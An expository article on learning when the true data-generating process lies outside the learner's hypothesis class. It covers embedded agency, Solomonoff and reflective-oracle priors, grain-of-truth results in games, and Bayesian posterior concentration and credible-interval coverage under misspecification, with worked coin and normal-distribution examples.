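# Learning when the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class

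## What it means for the truth to lie outside the hypothesis class

A learner, such as a statistician or a computer program, usually starts with a set of candidate descriptions of the thing under study, called its hypothesis class, and uses data to choose among them. A doctor's class might be the diseases that could explain a fever, and an economist's might be all straight-line relations between wages and prices. Much of the mathematical theory of learning assumes that one description in the class is exactly right. Its best-known theorems show that, under that assumption, a learner with enough data will forecast about as well as someone who knew the right description from the start. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, had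 made this assumption.

A problem is realizable when the process that generates the data belongs to the hypothesis class and, if the learner weights hypotheses by probability, has a weight above zero. Game theorists say that the starting beliefs of a learner who gives the true process such a weight contain a "grain of truth". Statisticians call a class misspecified when it leaves the true process out. The problem of learning under misspecification is to determine what a learner should do in that case and what guarantees are possible.

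### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose that a coin is fair and that the learner does not allow for this. The learner considers only two hypotheses: that every flip has a 1/4 chance of heads, or that every flip has a 3/4 chance. The prior is the weight that each hypothesis gets before any data arrive, here one half each. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the weights after the data:

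P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e) is the prior-weighted average of P(e | h) over all the hypotheses. If the first flip lands heads, the weight of the 3/4 hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The learner forecasts the next flip with the posterior predictive, which is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities. After one head, it gives another head a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

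Before the first flip, the same average is exactly 1/2, which is correct, but averaging two wrong hypotheses does not add the fair coin to the class. Under both hypotheses the coin has a lasting bias, so the learner treats a head as evidence that later heads are more likely. Its prior therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 5/16, while the probability for a fair coin is 1/4.

To measure how wrong a forecast is, theorists often use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A forecast of 3/4 for heads costs 0.288 nats if the coin lands heads and 1.386 if it lands tails. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected extra log loss per observation from forecasting with a distribution q when the truth is p:

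KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

For the 3/4 hypothesis this comes to ½ ln(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.144 nats per flip. The 1/4 hypothesis has the same value by symmetry, so the two are tied for closest to the truth in the class. In 100 flips, a forecaster who sticks to either will lose, on average, about 14 nats more than one who always gives heads a probability of ½.

Regret is a different kind of yardstick. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best hypothesis in hindsight:

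regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any hypothesis in the class)

Unlike KL divergence, which compares a hypothesis with the truth, regret compares the learner with the hypotheses, so one can compute it from the data without knowing what process produced them.

### Whether an agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains it

The coin learner can easily fix its problem by adding the missing hypothesis. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside the world it studies has no such remedy. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and interacts with it only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can start with all the possibilities and rule them out one by one. Emmy lives inside the environment she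 is trying to understand and is smaller than it. An exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of her, which would already be as "big" as she is and leave no room for anything else.

Kosoy argues that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, because it has to do calculations with all of its hypotheses and each must therefore take less computation than the agent itself. Kosoy's second argument does not depend on size. An agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map, however detailed, and lay the road to prove it wrong. They find the same problem in rock-paper-scissors, where two players who are both trying to win cannot both predict the other better than chance. The assumption that each has a correct model of the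 other may therefore be inconsistent, whereas assuming a correct model in ordinary machine learning is merely unrealistic.

Unlimited computing power does not solve this problem either. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers, roughly, every environment a program could simulate, but no program can compute AIXI itself. A world containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, so theorems that assume realizability do not apply there.

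Some reinforcement learning researchers also make this claim about size, which they call the big world hypothesis. Javed and Sutton, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hold that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalize this in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). Their agent is an automaton, a machine with inputs, outputs and an internal state, that runs inside a universal computer. Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells whose simple rules can simulate any computation. They prove that an agent of any size is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states.

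A good objection to all this is that an exact description can be shorter than the thing it describes. The first billion digits of pi would fill a library, but a program that prints them fits on a page. Self-reference need not cause an infinite regress either. Quines are programs that print their own complete source code, and a world can contain a complete description of itself in a similar way. The description covers everything except the place where it will sit, then adds an instruction to fill that place with the description. One reader who commented on the online version of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models* thought that their claim might not necessarily be true and could not tell what assumptions it rested on.

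Counting states supports a weaker version of the size argument. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so if the rest of the world has more than n bits, the memory cannot have a separate state for every way the rest might be. An agent with such a memory therefore could not store whatever world it happened to be in. It might still store the actual world, if that world is regular enough to have a short description.

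Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, makes the objection rigorous. He divides a universe into a computer and everything else, and assumes that some program can calculate how the universe evolves and that the computer can run any program. He then defines a procedure that takes a program, supposes that the computer starts out loaded with it, and calculates the state of the whole universe some fixed time later. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is a program that does what this procedure would do if given that program's own text. If the computer is loaded with this program and given the initial state of everything outside the computer, it will eventually halt and print the later state of the entire universe, including the computer itself. However, it finishes the calculation after the moment that the calculation describes.

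The two formal results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about size. Lewandowski and colleagues put a finite agent in an unbounded environment. Wolpert gives the computer a memory that can grow as needed, and assumes finite surroundings when sketching how this might work in our own universe. Wolpert's computer also starts with the true laws and the complete state of its surroundings, which a learner lacks.

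Demski and Garrabrant accept the main point of the objection. They write that an agent smaller than the world might well "know the true physics and initial conditions" but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They reply that knowing a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense also requires being able to calculate P(e | h), the probability of what was observed if the hypothesis is true, because Bayes' rule uses this number. A learner that cannot calculate it does not know how much credit to give the hypothesis when evidence comes in, even if the hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. For example, someone can know a rule that determines every digit of pi without knowing the trillionth digit.

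Mathematics is a harder case. Demski and Garrabrant note that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematical statements therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the beliefs of a learner who updates it on one proved theorem after another will swing back and forth instead of settling.

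So the size argument holds in a weaker form than the slogan that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. A small exact description of the world may exist, and an agent may even have it. But the agent will generally lack an exact description from which it can derive forecasts before the events happen, and a learner can only use hypotheses that allow this.

### What can fail without a true hypothesis

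Kosoy explains that when the truth is in the prior, theorems on the "merging of opinions" show that the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens. When the truth is not in the prior, Bayesian reasoning does not guarantee this in general. The learner is still guaranteed never to do much worse, in total log loss, than any hypothesis to which it gave a fair prior weight, but Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong for anyone who wants more than that. They don't give examples, but the coin provides some.

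The posterior can oscillate forever. Each head multiplies the odds of the 3/4 hypothesis against the 1/4 hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. With a fair coin, that lead keeps returning to zero and changing sign, and the learner keeps switching from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

The learner's probabilities may also be badly calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. When the learner is confident in the 3/4 hypothesis for a long stretch, it forecasts heads with probability close to 75%, but heads come up about half the time.

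Estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad. In the coin example, the learner's estimate of the chance of heads is never off by more than 1/4, but the error has no limit for quantities without an upper bound. For example, moving one thousandth of the probability in a correct forecast of insurance claims onto a claim of ten billion dollars raises the expected claim by ten million dollars. The altered forecast's KL divergence from the truth is only about 0.001 nats, less than almost any other mistake would produce. A learner whose class contained this forecast and no better one would predict well but budget far too much for claims.

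The remaining two items, latent variables and causal structure, are not directly visible in the data. Latent variables are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain the data, such as a pupil's "ability" behind a set of exam scores. If the class allows for only one ability but the scores reflect two, the learner will still estimate a single value, which may not correspond to anything in the pupil. Learning causal structure can fail in the same way. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because of hot weather. A learner whose hypotheses include no common cause has to infer that one causes the other. It may forecast both quite well but be wrong about the effect of banning ice cream.

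### Where the data come from

Theorists have proved guarantees for misspecified learners under three different assumptions about where the data come from, and a guarantee that holds under one assumption may fail under another.

The mildest case is that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like coin flips. Each hypothesis then has a definite KL divergence from the truth, average losses converge as data accumulate, and it makes sense to speak of the closest model in the class. Some results need only the weaker assumption that the process is ergodic, roughly meaning that it converges to a stable long-run distribution. Kosoy regards even this as too strong for realistic cases, because in the physical world the interesting things happen before equilibrium.

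A much harsher assumption is that the data can be any sequence and need not come from any distribution. The worst case is an adversary who knows the learner's method. Such an adversary could control the coin and show tails whenever the learner gives heads a probability of at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. The Bayesian learner starts at 1/2 and sees tails, drops to 3/8 and sees heads, then returns to 1/2, and the cycle repeats forever. Its average loss is 0.837 nats per flip, compared with 0.693 for always giving heads a probability of 1/2. But its regret is exactly zero after every second flip, because each of the two hypotheses has also lost an average of 0.837 nats per flip on this alternating sequence. A learner can therefore have zero regret and still predict badly if every hypothesis in the class predicts badly.

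In the remaining setting, the environment responds to what the learner does. A forecast doesn't change the weather, but a driver who takes one road never finds out how long the other would have taken. Comparing the driver with the best strategy in hindsight requires knowing what would have happened under different choices, so guarantees for passive prediction do not carry over automatically. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations together, as one sequence, using a very broad mixture of distributions that programs can approximate. The process that generates its actions lies outside that mixture, so they treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They show that even when the environment simply echoes each action back, the mixture never reliably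 learns the echo for some sequences of actions. A version rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one does learn it, along with every other deterministic environment in the class they consider. They leave open whether the agent's own policy would ever produce the harmful sequences.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) distinguishes environments that react only to what the agent has done, the usual case, from those that depend on the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation. Markets, institutions and other agents can form expectations about a policy and act on them in advance. The standard thought experiment is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched.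 Kosoy counts such cases as a special kind of non-realizability, since an agent cannot fully model something that is modelling the agent.

### The rival answers

Another reader of *Embedded World-Models* doubted that a general theory would help here. The reader objected that theories of ideal reasoning usually consist of a rule for searching through every strategy an agent could carry out, and that the rule itself requires too much computation to be one of those strategies. On this view, the theory describes only the extra advantage that a real agent can never have. The objection applies much more strongly to some of the answers below than to others.

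Some researchers enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, using either priors over all programs or reflective oracles, which let agents reason about agents as powerful as themselves. Others keep the limited class and trust ordinary Bayesian updating, relying on theorems about which wrong models will gain the most probability. A third group also updates by Bayes' rule but gives each observation less weight, so that the learner does not become certain of a wrong model too quickly. Many statisticians compare or combine models by how well they predict held-out data, rather than asking which model is true. In online learning theory, the aim is low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class on any sequence. Calibration researchers drop the comparison with a class and instead require forecasts to pass certain tests against what happens. Kosoy and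 Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism uses incomplete hypotheses, each of which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Other researchers judge a model by the decisions that people or machines make with it, and tolerate any error that does not harm those decisions.

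## Making the hypothesis class large enough to contain the truth

Adding the missing hypothesis to the coin learner's class would repair it. The most ambitious answer to misspecification is to start the learner with every hypothesis that a computer could calculate with. If the laws of nature are computable, then some program generates the probabilities of everything the learner will ever observe, and a class containing all programs includes that one.

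### A prior over all programs

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach in the 1960s, found a way to spread belief over infinitely many programs. The Solomonoff prior gives a program T the weight

w(T) = 2^(−K(T))

Here K(T) is the length in bits of the shortest description of T on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight. The programs may use random numbers, so each one defines a probability distribution over sequences. The program for a fair coin is among the shortest. The learner updates by Bayes' rule and forecasts with the posterior predictive.

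The proof that this works takes a few lines. The probability that the whole mixture, ξ, gives to some data x is a sum with one term for each program. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true program, μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) × ln 2 nats, however long the data run. This holds on any sequence, and regret guarantees rely on it. If μ generates the data, the expected excess is the sum of the KL divergences at every step. Because this sum stays bounded, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

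Suppose the shortest description of the true process takes 1,000 bits. Over an infinite future, the learner will lose on average at most 693 nats more than someone who knew the process from the start, and its expected divergence from the truth will exceed 0.01 nats on fewer than 70,000 observations. A forecaster who sticks to one of the two wrong coins would reach 693 nats of extra loss in about 5,000 flips, and that loss would keep growing.

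The argument doesn't require independent draws or an ergodic process, so Kosoy's complaint about theorems that only hold at equilibrium doesn't apply to it. However, it only concerns forecasts. If two programs always give the same forecasts, their relative weights never change, and the learner never finds out which is right.

Bayesian nonparametrics applies the same idea to ordinary statistics. A statistician might allow mixtures of any number of bell curves, which can come close to almost any smooth distribution, instead of assuming that the data follow one bell curve with an unknown centre and width. The exact truth may then have zero prior weight. But if the prior gives some weight to every KL-divergence neighbourhood of the truth, the forecasts' average divergence from the truth still falls to zero for independent draws.

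### Why a predictor falls outside its own class

The mixture over all programs is not computable, and neither is any other predictor that converges to the truth on every computable sequence. Given any program F that forecasts bits, a second program can run F and always output a bit to which F gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but F loses at least 0.693 nats on every bit of it and so never converges to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant observe that AIXI, which uses such a mixture, is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

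AIXI is more powerful than any environment in its hypothesis class. This does no harm when the agent studies a passive world, but it puts a second AIXI outside the first one's class. Widening the class to include AIXI doesn't help, because a predictor for the larger class usually has to be even more powerful.

In game theory, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) studied players who play a game repeatedly while updating their beliefs about one another. They assumed that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They proved that if every player also maximizes expected payoff, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The assumption is hard to satisfy because what players do depends on what they believe, so the class of strategies has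 to include the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Finding a reasonably large class with this property became known as the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the one with no final round. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who may be playing tit-for-tat, a patient player can do better by cooperating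 after a defection to restore mutual cooperation, but every strategy in the enlarged class responds to a defection by defecting.

### Closing the class with a randomizing oracle

Leike and colleagues found a class that is both large and closed. They used a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that programs can query for answers they could not compute. A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input and a number p. It returns 1 if T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. T may itself query the same oracle.

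This would lead to a paradox if the oracle were not allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program T queries the oracle about whether T is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returns 1, T always outputs 0, and if it always returns 0, T always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to answer this query with a fair coin flip. T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

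The hypothesis class can consist of every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. (Where a program might run forever without an output, the oracle reassigns the missing probability.) Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture over this class belongs to the class, and that for each environment in it, some program with access to the oracle implements an optimal policy. The policy queries the oracle for which of two actions has the higher expected value, and follows the oracle's random answer if they tie. A Bayesian agent can therefore meet other Bayesian agents of equal power and still have a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true environment positive probability. Leike gives the proofs for games with several agents in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

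No program can compute a reflective oracle, but at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though it never indicates how close they are. The program guesses the answers to the first k questions, runs the programs involved for k steps to check that the guesses are consistent, and then moves on to k + 1. If it finds no consistent guesses, it goes back and revises earlier ones.

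In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. Their first main theorem does this for infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs, in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player gives some weight to every strategy that is computable with a shared reflective oracle, and plays optimally given its beliefs. With probability one, play eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

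The other main theorem covers any computable game whose players do not know what game they are playing, or even that other players exist. Bayes-optimal players may explore too little to learn such a game, so the players in this theorem use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player is within any chosen margin of its best response tends to one, and the strategies are limit-computable.

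Both theorems have to avoid earlier impossibility results. John Nachbar showed that learning to predict one's opponents conflicts with a set of natural-looking conditions on the class. One condition is that every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that picks only actions the randomized one plays with more than some minimum probability. The oracle class violates this condition. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random real number to each payoff prevents convergence, because a rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly equal value, and the noise breaks every tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it requires the oracle to balance the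 players' beliefs very precisely.

The shared oracle is the most demanding assumption. Many reflective oracles exist, and a strategy computable with one may not be computable with another, so players with different oracles could again fall outside each other's hypothesis classes. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind.

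*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes the learner in the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions of both converge to the truth, without assuming that the process is stationary or ergodic. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and has the grain of truth property. This class covers the agent's own actions, which came from outside its mixture in Wyeth and Hutter's echo example.

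Hypotheses of this kind can link an agent's choice to the choices of others. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a Solomonoff prior gives it more weight. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can then treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, whereas in standard game theory the rational choice is to defect. Given a grain of truth, such agents provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The theorem does not guarantee that the beliefs about these correlations are correct.

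### What a bounded learner gets

Nobody can build any of these reasoners. A limit-computable strategy can run indefinitely, but a learner has to act at some point, and its guesses may still be wrong by then. If the search for a reflective oracle stops at stage k, it gives only approximate answers to the first k questions and none to the rest. A learner that uses these answers is an ordinary program, so the argument about F applies to it, and a slightly larger program can run it and do the opposite. Leike and colleagues hope that such approximations will lead to practical methods. That may happen, but their convergence theorems assume that the class contains the truth, and the approximation's class may not.

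Under Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, this condition is permanent. If an agent is far smaller than its world, they argue, it may lack the capacity for the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one to whatever it is currently experiencing. As summarized in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that this advice will still apply as computers get faster, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which leaves it more to model, and because the other computers in the world get faster too.

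The same work contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), according to which neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are converging on a shared model of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds might arrive at the function that generates the real world, and need no further learning there. But convergence would not show that the shared model is complete, since the networks could all be leaving out the same things.

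Lewandowski and colleagues try to say exactly what extra capacity buys. Because their agent is finite, some patterns of behaviour are too long for it to produce. They define its interactivity as

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

where K is again the length of the shortest program, and the second term allows that program to consult the past. Interactivity is high when what the agent will do is complex but predictable from its history. They prove that the highest interactivity open to an agent with capacity C lies, up to constants, between a fixed fraction of C and C itself. A larger agent can therefore achieve more, but every agent has a ceiling.

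A second theorem states that an agent maximizing a practical version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. This version is the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus those of a copy that keeps learning. It is zero for a predictor that never learns, so the claim about learning follows almost directly from the definition. An agent with a different goal, such as winning at noughts and crosses, might lose nothing if it stopped learning after finding a perfect strategy.

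In their experiment the agent's only observations were its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The agent trained one network to choose action sequences that a learning predictor could forecast but a frozen copy of that predictor could not. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, kept doing this by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised their score a lot, and widening the layers raised it slightly. Networks with ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. ReLU networks can represent many functions that linear ones cannot, but this richer class did worse here because training failed to find its good members. The networks had at most four layers and planned ten steps ahead, and the authors think instability in their training method may explain part of the difference.

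Increasing a learner's capacity can remove the problem when the environment is fixed and small enough, as with the coin. When the learner is part of a much larger world, more capacity usually only reduces the problem, and by how much depends on what the learner is predicting. A larger class can approximate the regularities of weather or planetary motion ever more closely. Against an opponent that can run the learner and do the opposite, a larger class does not help if the opponent grows too, and the loss stays at or above 0.693 nats per bit at every size.

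## Bayesian updating settles on the closest available model

A learner that cannot expand its hypothesis class to include the truth can still apply Bayes' rule within that class. Theorems going back to the 1960s show that, under conditions many common models meet, the posterior concentrates on the closest model, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This is also the model in the class that forecasts best by log loss.

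### Why the closest model gains the most weight

When Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, each observation adds one term to the logarithm of their odds:

ln [P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data)] = ln [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + Σ ln [h₁(xᵢ) / h₂(xᵢ)]

If the observations are independent draws from a distribution p, the average term in the sum converges to its expected value, KL(p‖h₂) − KL(p‖h₁), by the law of large numbers. The log odds therefore grow roughly as n times this difference, while the prior contributes only a constant.

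Suppose the coin learner, whose hypotheses give heads a chance of 1/4 or 3/4, faces a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The divergences are 0.274 nats per flip for the 1/4 hypothesis and 0.054 for the 3/4 hypothesis, so the log odds in favour of 3/4 rise by about 0.22 per flip on average. After 100 flips their expected value is 22, which corresponds to odds of about 3.5 billion to one. The learner then gives heads a probability of almost exactly 3/4. An average with 70% of the weight on the 3/4 hypothesis would have given the correct 60%, but Bayes' rule assumes that a single hypothesis generated all the data, so the posterior weights do not settle on the best average.

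Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the closest models the prior allows, a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. If the class contains the true model, the carrier contains only that model. Otherwise it may contain several, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

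Many textbook models meet the conditions. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) found that exponential models, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, meet them under mild assumptions. Bunke and Milhaud (1998) gave more explicit conditions in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*. For a learner fitting a normal curve, it is enough that the true distribution has a positive density and a finite variance, and that the prior is reasonably well spread.

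Classes with infinitely many hypotheses raise two difficulties. The closest model may have no prior weight of its own, so the hypotheses near it have to gain the weight instead. And among infinitely many bad hypotheses, some will fit the data well by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, deal with each difficulty by a separate condition. They choose a distance εₙ that shrinks as the sample grows, and require that

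prior weight near the closest model ≥ e^(−Lnεₙ²)

for some constant L. "Near" means that the log-likelihood ratio between a hypothesis and the closest model has a mean and a mean square of at most εₙ². The second condition limits the size of the class. It should take no more than e^(nεₙ²) sets to cover the hypotheses in any band farther out, where each set is closed under averaging and the data can tell all of it apart from the closest model. The posterior weight beyond a fixed multiple of εₙ then goes to zero.

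*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts weight near the closest model but the posterior does not settle there. In their proof, the probability that a set of hypotheses gives to the data is a product of successive forecasts, each an average over the set. If the set is closed under averaging, each of these forecasts is itself a member of the set. The set's share of the posterior must then shrink exponentially if every member is worse than the closest model by some minimum amount. If the set is not closed, its averages may forecast better than any of its members, just as an equal mixture of the 1/4 and 3/4 coins forecasts a fair coin perfectly. Some infinite classes contain enough bad hypotheses with good averages to keep the posterior away from the closest model. This cannot continue indefinitely in a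 finite class, because each hypothesis on its own is a set closed under averaging.

### Data that depend on their past

The theorems so far assume independent draws, which excludes most records of prices, weather or speech. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, needs much less. The main assumption is that for each hypothesis θ, the log of its likelihood relative to the truth, divided by the number of observations, converges to a limit. With its sign reversed, this limit is the divergence rate h(θ), which plays the part of the KL divergence per observation. Given some further conditions on the prior, the logarithm of the posterior density at θ changes in the long run by

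h(Θ) − h(θ)

per observation, where h(Θ) is the lowest rate that the class can offer. This is the coin calculation again, for data with almost any kind of memory. Shalizi thinks it hard to see how Bayesian updating could work under a much weaker assumption, since a hypothesis's past success would then say little about its future success.

The conditions on the prior are harder to meet. A hypothesis that the sequence observed so far will repeat forever fits the past perfectly and will soon fail, but by then another hypothesis of the same kind fits the longer past. To stop such hypotheses from dominating the posterior, the prior has to give them weight that shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence, at a rate of more than 2h(Θ) per observation. A class that is further from the truth therefore needs a stricter prior. Since h(Θ) depends on the truth, nobody can verify the condition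 from the prior alone. Another of the conditions, which Shalizi calls "frankly annoying", concerns how quickly the likelihoods converge.

Shalizi's main example is a process that emits 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. The learner considers every model in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, for any finite k, and in which no symbol ever has probability zero. All these models are false, because working out whether a block is complete can require looking back any distance. But models with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so h(Θ) is zero. The posterior keeps moving towards longer memories without settling on any model, and the learner's forecasts become accurate. Even so, the learner always gives some probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which the process never produces.

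When h(Θ) is above zero, Shalizi's bound on the remaining error implies that, in the long run, the forecast probability of any event at the next step should be off by no more than the square root of h(Θ). For the fair coin, the bound is 0.38 and the actual error never exceeds 0.25. With dependent data, it is safer to treat the bound as a limit on average error, because h(Θ) is itself an average over time. For example, a weather model that is accurate except on the day after a storm has a low divergence rate but is badly wrong after every storm.

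### A justification that needs no true model

The convergence theorems only describe what happens with a great deal of data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) defend Bayes' rule for samples of any size, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews their argument. They treat updating as a choice among all the ways of distributing belief over the hypotheses. A good distribution q should favour hypotheses that fit the data, but should not stray from the prior without reason. The ordinary posterior is the q that minimizes

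(q-weighted average of the hypotheses' log losses on the data) + KL(q‖prior)

This holds because the sum equals KL(q‖posterior) − ln P(data). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q is the posterior.

After the coin learner sees its first head, keeping its prior of one half on each hypothesis gives an average loss of 0.837 nats and a penalty of zero. If it moves all its belief to the 3/4 hypothesis, the loss falls to 0.288, but the penalty is 0.693, for a total of 0.981. The Bayesian posterior puts 3/4 of the weight on that hypothesis, with a loss of 0.562 and a penalty of 0.131. Its total of 0.693 is the lowest that any distribution can achieve.

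This argument does not require any hypothesis to be true, but it does require reasons for using the KL penalty and log loss. The KL penalty is justified because it makes updating coherent, meaning that a learner reaches the same posterior whether it processes the data all at once or in batches. Log loss is justified because it is the only scoring rule that both rewards honest forecasts and depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

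Jewson concludes that the posterior remains valid for anyone who agrees that this sum is a suitable measure of candidate beliefs. This is a substantial condition, because someone who cares about money or patients' lives may have no reason to score hypotheses by log loss. The argument also doesn't justify giving fit and closeness to the prior equal weight. Halving the weight on fit produces a slower update that is optimal for the reweighted sum and still gives the same answer whether the data are processed all at once or in batches. The optimization view therefore makes ordinary Bayesian updating reasonable without a true model, but it also makes a family of other updates reasonable.

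### Confidence in the wrong amount

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for the parameters of a correct, smooth model approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Bayesians report credible intervals, which contain 95% of the posterior, and the theorem implies that about 95% of these intervals, over repeated samples, will contain the true value.

In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) extend the first part of this to false models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable), and that estimate converges to the parameter of the closest model. But the second part fails, because the posterior generally has the wrong width.

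Suppose a learner estimates the mean of normal data, assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The closest model still has the right mean, but the learner's 95% intervals are too narrow. After n observations, the interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, whose standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore contains the true mean only if the sample mean lands within 0.98 standard deviations of it, which happens about 67% of the time. More data do not improve coverage, because the interval and the error in the sample mean shrink at the same rate. Coverage would drop to about 16% if the true variance were 100, and with a variance of 1/4 the intervals would be too wide and cover the mean 99.99% of the time.

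The general formula involves two quantities. One is V, the curvature of the KL divergence at the closest model, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. The other is J, the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there, which measures how much one observation differs from the next in the direction it pulls the estimate. For a single parameter:

variance of the posterior ≈ 1 / (nV)

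variance of the estimate over repeated samples ≈ J / (nV²)

With several parameters, the second expression becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because J is between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two variances agree. In the example, V is 1 and J is 4. Bayes' rule uses the spread of the observations that the model assumes, while the sandwich formula estimates it from the data.

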